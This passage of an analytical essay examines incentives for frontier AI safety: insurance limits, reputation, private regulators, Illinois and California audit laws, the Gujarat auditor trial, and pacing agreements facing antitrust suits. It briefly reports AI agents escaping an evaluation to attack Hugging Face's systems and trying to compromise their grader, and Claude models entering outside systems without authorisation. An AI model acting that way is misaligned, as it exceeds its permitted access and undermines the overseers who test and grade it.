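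Shavell thought insurers could check safety devices more easily than how well a utility trained its operators. Much of the care an AI developer takes is more like training operators. An insurer can confirm that a company ran a test, but will find it harder to tell how thoroughly the testers looked for failures and what the managers did about the ones they found.

A legal requirement to buy insurance is also of little use if nobody sells it. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. It would take 20,000 such policies to cover a $1 trillion disaster. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale doesn't exist. He has an interest in drawing attention to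 the gap, but Anthropic described a very similar one in its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned that, in a worst case, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Smaller losses already exceed the available cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit, but it can't pay out more than it is worth.

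Many ordinary insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Standard wording now lets an insurer refuse claims for injury or property damage caused by generative AI, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains. Some specialised AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out most large language models if read strictly.

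The market may recover. Insurers first excluded cyberattacks from their ordinary policies and then developed separate cover for them, according to National Law Review. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help AI insurance develop. But a market that can cover faulty software and rogue purchases may still be far too small to cover a catastrophe. In the example, a compulsory policy with a limit of $10 billion would raise the expected cost of carelessness only from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. The limit would have to exceed $200 billion before the $3 billion precaution paid for itself.

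Small policies can still lead to useful inspections. Insurers often run simulated tests to estimate how likely a system is to make errors before they agree to cover it, which the Hindustan Times article calls a de facto audit. However, an insurer with $50 million at stake loses the same amount whether an accident costs $60 million or $1 trillion. It has good reason to look for common, moderate failures but little extra reason to look for catastrophic ones, so it has the same blind spot as a judgment-proof company. (Nuclear operators have dealt with this partly by insuring and inspecting one another.)

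Shavell also considered other remedies. The law could let only companies with enough assets do dangerous work, but this would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. In frontier AI, it would also leave only the richest companies. Shavell returned to this drawback, which compulsory insurance shares, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Safety regulation and criminal penalties avoid the problem of limited assets, though regulators have to know what to require. Since each remedy had flaws, he suggested in 1986 that a combination would probably work best. Some people in the AI industry have called for a government backstop. This would help victims, but if it cost careful and careless developers the same, it would weaken their incentives to be careful, as insurance does when insurers are badly informed.

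### The race to the top

Reputation can affect a company before the company has harmed anyone. Amodei's version of this idea, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to copy it. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no central direction and people tend to underestimate it.

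Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

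The payoff table shows why this could matter. Suppose that when only one developer rushes, it loses staff and customers worth 1.5 to the careful one.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **A rushes** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Being careful is now better whatever the rival does, because 3 is more than 2.5 and 1.5 is more than 1. In the earlier game, the reputational penalty hurt a lone rusher without helping the careful developer. Here the careful developer gains what the rusher loses, so it has a reason to be the first to take care. Any transfer above 1 removes the trap, but below 1 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

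We don't know whether the real transfer is large enough. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he doesn't measure how much the other companies changed or what they gave up to do so. Practices that require little sacrifice probably spread this way much more easily than those that would make a company lose its lead. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down about how much recruits care about it.

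Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also contains a conflict, because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety, and he thinks the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. Amodei defends the strategy by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he doesn't think reputation alone is enough, since the same essay calls for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of AI development.

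Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued more simply for market discipline, saying that customers will not buy unsafe products. This is plausible when the customer is the person who gets hurt. If a coding assistant deletes files, the business that bought it will soon notice and will probably switch to another supplier. Competition can therefore make AI products more reliable without a regulator.

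Reputation does much less to protect people who aren't customers. If a business buys a coding assistant and a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital, the business loses nothing, and it may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Customers also can't see most of the relevant facts, such as which tests a company skipped. Some accidents happen before there is a product to buy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they were taking part in an evaluation, so no customer's choice of product could have prevented it. Customers might punish a company after a disaster, but outsiders will already have been harmed.

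### Markets for private regulators

Outsiders who can't inspect an AI company need someone to do it for them. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market of competing private regulators. A government would set an outcome, such as public confidence in road safety, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would keep testing the regulators and could suspend or revoke the licences of those that fail.

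The private regulators turn the government's goals into technical requirements, which officials may lack the expertise to write. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argued that the prospect of customers would attract money and talent to develop better ways to regulate. Regulators could compete by meeting the government's standard more cheaply or with less disruption, but they would not compete on public safety, because the same standard would apply to all of them.

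But if the government can't tell whether a regulator meets the standard, AI companies will tend to choose the most lenient regulator. Road accidents happen often enough to expose a bad regulator fairly soon, but catastrophes are too rare for that. If a regulator's clients together run a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. With a 0.1% risk, the chance is about 99%, and few governments could tell the two regulators apart by their results. Governments would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to bring in from outside.

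How regulators are paid also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market as two populations, regulators and AI companies, with a government that sets the regulators' incentives. A bounty for each violation caught would pay nothing to a regulator so vigilant that its clients never broke the rules. A steady fee that the regulator forfeits if it misses something it should have caught would reward that vigilance. The model assumes that the government can make every AI company work with at least one regulator. A regulatory market therefore needs a central authority for licensing and enforcement, even though it spreads the daily work of oversight among regulators.

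### What California and Illinois enacted

Three American state laws passed in 2026 borrow parts of this approach, but none creates a full regulatory market.

| Law | Main provision | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year | In force from 1 January 2027; audits required from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state can designate expert auditors, but no developer has to use one | In force from 1 January 2027; rules for designation due by 1 January 2028 |
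| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state and follow rules on independence | Registry due by 1 January 2029; ban on unregistered auditors from the same date |

Illinois has the strongest requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that each developer hires its own auditor and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is a thousandth of the cost of the precaution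 in the earlier example, so the law will probably influence developers more through what the audits reveal than through the fines.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A California State Senate press release describes the scheme as voluntary. A company may pay its assessor market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. Careful developers might therefore pay for an audit to prepare for a lawsuit, but the scheme doesn't require careless developers to get one.

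AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. Under its main requirements (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), an auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or business interest would impair its independence, and can't seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have banned such jobs for twelve months afterwards. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an offending auditor from the registry.

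These rules should exclude some incompetent or openly compromised auditors. But an auditor in Illinois will still need the developer's business next year, and an auditor in California may too when the client pays. A randomised trial in India tested the effect of removing this dependence.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly reports from independent auditors, whom the factories choose and pay. The safeguards were strict on paper. The state recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

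Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
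- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention.

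Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. Under the new system, the overstatement fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the new system.

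About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when a factory exceeded the limit tenfold.

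Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks, because they introduced all three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own, though this comparison wasn't randomised. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

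### Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay

The Gujarat result is evidence against relying on registration and codes of conduct, because the old system already had certification, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports. None of these removed an auditor's need to please the customer. SB 813's ban on payment that depends on the outcome doesn't remove it either, since a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire a more lenient auditor next year.

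The pressure on auditors to keep their clients could be worse in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor that lost one client could look for another, but an auditor of frontier AI developers might have only five or ten possible clients. However, Duflo and colleagues suggest that a good reputation may be worth more to auditors in a market with few firms. They add that recent American experience shows that even very concentrated markets can fail to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

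A legislature could copy much of the Gujarat system. It could charge every large developer a fee, pay auditors from the resulting fund and have a public agency assign them. Each auditor might need to stay for several years, because it takes time to learn how a frontier laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments in complex settings. The agency could also send a second team to repeat some of the work. SB 813 contains no such provision, although it does require the state to set up procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their findings or keep poor records.

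Repeat checks would be harder in AI than in a factory, because honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while engineers using the same equipment on the same chimney should get similar readings. A bonus for agreement could teach evaluators to repeat the consensus. The checks would work best on questions of fact, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised or released the same version of the model that the auditor had examined. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, could answer more of these questions than an annual visitor, but they too may hesitate to report bad news if the company can replace them.

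Accurate audits would strengthen the other incentives. Insurers could charge careful developers less, courts could judge more easily whether a company had been negligent, and job candidates wouldn't have to rely on a company's own account of its practices. But a $100 billion company still couldn't pay for $1 trillion of harm, so the most dangerous decisions would need a penalty other than damages, such as an order not to release the model. In Gujarat, the audits mattered because the regulator could shut a factory down.

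This version of the case for incentives therefore needs some central power to collect the fees, assign the auditors and act on their findings, though developers could still decide how to make their models safe. Rival developers could set up such a fund themselves, but they would then be choosing the body that assigns their auditors.

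## The case for agreements among rival AI developers

Agreements among rivals appeal to people who think developers already want to be careful and rush mainly because they expect the others to. If that is right, developers need assurance that their rivals won't rush more than they need the threat of punishment, and they can start giving one another that assurance without waiting for a legislature. There are also few enough developers to make an agreement worth trying.

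The companies also know things that officials would take months to learn, such as which training methods produce the fastest gains and which tests are no longer very informative. They could revise an agreement within weeks if it turned out to cover the wrong thing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as ways to cooperate that could reduce catastrophic risks. These require little from a company beyond time and openness. Agreeing to slow down is a much larger sacrifice, because each member gives up progress, which could let a rival overtake it.

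### From the Hugging Face incident to a call for pacing

The question of a joint slowdown became more urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

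Employees of frontier developers called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose title became the usual name for the idea. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. According to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. People inside the companies thus described their own position as something very like an incentive trap.

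In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and this development could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but a more capable swarm with the same faults could do far more harm. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this was a worry rather than a calculated forecast. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

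Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause by June, before the incident, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei thought that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes that current models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on how companies use the time, since a developer that slows its training but moves no staff or computing power to safety research gains very little safety.

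### What each of the three steps would solve

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, which assesses AI models and their risks. The evaluators would check whether a developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic promised to admit such a team whatever its rivals did. It could do so because, as Holland & Knight notes, embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate.

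The evaluators' job is to check that developers keep their promises, so they have to be quick as well as honest. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma agree to be careful for a year. A developer that secretly rushes earns at a rate of 4 until its rival finds out, and at a rate of 1 afterwards, because the rival then rushes too. If the breach stays secret for a fraction h of the year, the cheat earns 4h + (1 − h), or 1 + 3h, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore more profitable only if it stays secret for more than eight months. An auditor who reports once a year would be too late to prevent that, but one with daily access might find the breach in time.

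This margin shrinks if a head start lasts. Suppose the cheating company's lead lets it go on earning at a rate of 2.5 after others discover the breach. Cheating is then profitable if it stays secret for more than four months. A head start could well last if a company's best model helps it build the next one.

The evaluators would also have to tell the other companies about a breach, at least in outline. Rivals need to know whether a developer kept its promise, but a full account of its training runs would reveal trade secrets. Embedded evaluators could protect those secrets by reporting only whether the company had complied. Someone would still have to choose and pay the evaluators, which would raise the same difficulties as it did with the Gujarat auditors.

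Under the next part of the plan, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate to set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight describes one option, a capability checkpoint. For example, once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified certifications of its alignment before developing or deploying it further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

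These limits would give the companies a shared definition of rushing, which evaluators need as a common standard. Evaluators can count computing power fairly easily, but a cap on it restricts developers less as they learn to do more with the same chips. Checkpoints track the danger more closely, but they depend on tests whose results experts may dispute, and a developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer an easy test.

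Global coordination, the last part of the plan, deals with developers outside the group. Suppose the members lead the outsiders by twelve months and agree to advance at half their normal speed. The outsiders catch up after 24 months, when the members have made only twelve months' worth of normal progress, so the agreement has delayed the frontier by twelve months. If the members advanced at three-quarters of normal speed, the outsiders would take 48 months to catch up, but the delay would still be twelve months. Whatever speed the members choose, they can't delay the frontier by more than their lead before the outsiders pass them.

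Gaining an extra year or two therefore requires a lead of that length, unless the outsiders also slow down. They might do so by agreement, or because the members' governments restrict their supply of chips. If outsiders could advance at only 80% of their normal speed and the members kept to half of theirs, the outsiders would need 40 months to catch up, and the delay would grow to 20 months. Followers who learn by copying the leaders' models would also slow down somewhat when the leaders did, so this simple calculation probably understates what a small group can achieve alone.

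### From an agreement to a law

In November, Amodei outlined American legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. A limit on recursive self-improvement would probably focus on how much of the research a developer hands over to AI, whereas a limit on the overall pace of AI development would also cover progress made by people.

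Amodei says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. A company can therefore adopt some of the rules before a law requires them, but it can also stop following them while they remain voluntary.

The first essay, in September, described coordination among companies, with government support where the law stood in the way. The November essay gave government a larger role, with democratic governments and industry governing the pace of AI together. This is a sensible way to deal with a company that refuses to join, because a law binds everyone in its territory. It also weakens the claim that rivals can escape the trap by themselves. Mowshowitz has a different doubt, that the plan relies on operational excellence and moderate caution to bring the risks down to an acceptable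 level. He agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects.

### What the companies praised and what they promised

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the September proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Their statements are easy to mistake for promises. The table separates the two, using the account of the lawsuit by Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and, for Meta, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. (The accord is a voluntary agreement that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September.)

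| Company | What its leader praised | What it committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the plan | Embedded evaluators, the accord, and first steps towards the November principles |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators and the accord |
| Google | Hassabis called the essay the right path forward | The accord |
| xAI | Musk wrote "Dario is right" | The accord |
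| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards | The accord |

Hassabis also connected Amodei's essay with his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which he had made two months earlier. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Such cooperation goes further than praise, but it doesn't commit the companies to any particular limit.

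Anthropic made its offer first and OpenAI matched it, which fits the idea that developers are waiting for assurance. But this is weak evidence that the same companies would slow down together, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Neither embedded evaluators nor the accord limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

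The accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. The accord describes four layers of controls, from checks inside a company up to a committee of its board. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for each layer.

| Layer | Agreed milestone |
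|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
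| An independent board committee that oversees the other layers | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The accord carries no penalties and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it, and two companies might both pass after very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and left open the possibility that these might become law.

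The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach based on corporate self-policing. In June, by contrast, Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. He also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days.

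The deadlines improve on the original text because journalists and rivals can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. A company that misses its deadline gives the others a reason to doubt its remaining promises. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the auditor examined the right things, and the pledge that board committees would "aim" to meet leaves room for delay. Even if they complied fully, the companies would still be racing, but the improved monitoring could be worth having because pacing would need much the same monitoring.

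### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts read as a ban on unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without studying their effects. Courts judge restraints that form part of a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

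A pact to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output even if sales did not fall, because competitors would be limiting the quality of their products or the pace of improvement. If a court found that the pact's only purpose was to restrict output, it would be illegal per se, and Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save it. The firm contrasts a collective promise to slow down with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably treat the two very differently, even though both might cause the same delay.

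The Supreme Court rejected a comparable safety argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that this would lead to dangerous work. The Court replied in effect that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could argue that their case differs because the danger is greater, but they would still be asking judges to accept the kind of safety defence that the Court rejected in the engineers' case.

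Existing law allows more limited cooperation. In 2014, federal agencies said competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats as long as they didn't exchange sensitive facts about prices, output or plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. AI companies can probably share reports of incidents, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques on the same basis. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures partial protection. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned collaboration. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation is much riskier.

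This explains why Amodei and Lehane could disagree about whether the companies needed a waiver. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei as wanting the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He said officials wouldn't need to take part in those conversations. Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. He was probably right about most safety talks, but the companies probably would need one to agree on an actual limit on pace, which supports Amodei's view.

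A statutory exemption would protect companies by taking defined conduct outside the antitrust laws. A safe harbour would protect them only while they met certain conditions, such as keeping prices out of their discussions. Agency guidance is weaker, because it only describes how officials intend to use their discretion. It may persuade judges, but it doesn't bind them or stop private citizens from suing. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could model new legislation on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Without new legislation, the agencies could still say that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

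Private lawsuits could deter an agreement because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the damages. In the two-developer game, each company gains 2 by moving from mutual rushing to mutual care. If each expected to lose more than 2 in court because of the agreement, both would prefer to keep rushing. An exemption would remove this expected loss, while guidance would remove only the part that comes from federal enforcement.

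The administration has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for one while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He also compared seeking both to "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law could accommodate safety coordination. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October the companies had nevertheless asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

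### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name in the case). They claim that the companies breached Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

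The plaintiffs in the Sherman Act lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it in their replies. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption before starting work, and the plaintiffs present this as evidence of intent.

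The claimed injury is unusual too. Antitrust plaintiffs normally point to a price increase, but these subscribers say they will pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Levine reports that they concede the alleged agreement is too recent to have visibly affected the products, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

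The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Musk praised an essay in three words without specifying anything that xAI would do, and OpenAI's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict any company's output. The weeks of private work among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could matter more if the plaintiffs obtain records showing that the companies discussed limits on pace. Proponents of pacing could give rivals more assurance by replacing vague public statements with precise limits, but those limits would be harder to defend in court and would provide the evidence that the plaintiffs lack.

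Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. By 16 November, a federal judge had denied the company's bid to separate itself, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision didn't settle whether the alleged agreement existed or was unlawful. The court scheduled its initial case conference for 23 December.

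The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or federal agencies for regulation.

### Whether a pacing agreement would be a cartel

A cartel profits by withholding something customers want. A pacing agreement could do this even if its founders meant well. Each company would spend less on training and could keep charging the same subscription price, whether or not it did any extra safety work. The plaintiffs say the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly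 argues that AI companies can deliver safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

Kanter's argument applies to faults that customers notice, but much less to a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. A developer that slows down alone to prevent such a catastrophe may fall behind a less careful one. Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs quote the same words as evidence of a commercial motive. Both readings are possible, because an agreement that removes the commercial disadvantage of being careful also removes competitive pressure.

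Companies could make an agreement look less like a cartel by publishing its terms, setting an end date, keeping prices and customers out of their discussions, and spending a fixed share of the money they save on safety research that evaluators could inspect. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, share little sensitive information and preserve independent decisions. But companies that agree to a common limit on pace give up an important independent decision. Good drafting can reduce this legal problem but probably can't remove it without help from the government.

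### Newcomers and the power to write the rules

Ferguson worries that the leading companies would use safety rules as "barriers to entry" to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, described Amodei's proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation in their favour. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar case against Amodei's earlier proposals, which included giving the federal government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compared the proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic medicines couldn't enter the market. Lawmakers have raised the same concern about the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

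This objection is stronger against some rules than others. A limit on progress at the frontier holds back only the companies already there, and smaller developers could use the time to catch up. Compulsory audits and tests cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, but lawmakers can exempt small companies, as Illinois did in its audit law.

But if exempt newcomers can advance at full speed while the leaders hold back, they eventually become leaders, and the original members have less reason to keep their promises. The members will then want the limits to cover the newcomers too, which is what critics fear. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would handle this better than a fixed list of companies, since a newcomer would be unrestricted until it reached the frontier and would then face the same limits as everyone else. The incumbents shouldn't set that threshold, because each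 has an interest in where it falls.

Gomez's more basic objection is to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Most of the people an AI disaster would harm would have no vote in such a group. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the plaintiffs in Buist, fears that humans could lose control of AI if its safety depends on private agreements among profit-seeking companies. He and Amodei therefore both take the danger seriously and disagree mainly about who can be trusted to limit it.

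Supporters can reply that they don't want companies to be the only regulators. Amodei called for governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and his November outline would put the main rules into law. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements. The companies defend starting without government on the grounds that legislation takes time and the president has shown little interest in it. Shortly after the September essay, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". This is a reasonable defence of a temporary agreement but a poor one of a permanent agreement, and it would be more convincing if members agreed in advance that their limits would lapse once a law replaced them.

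### An agreement that leaves out China

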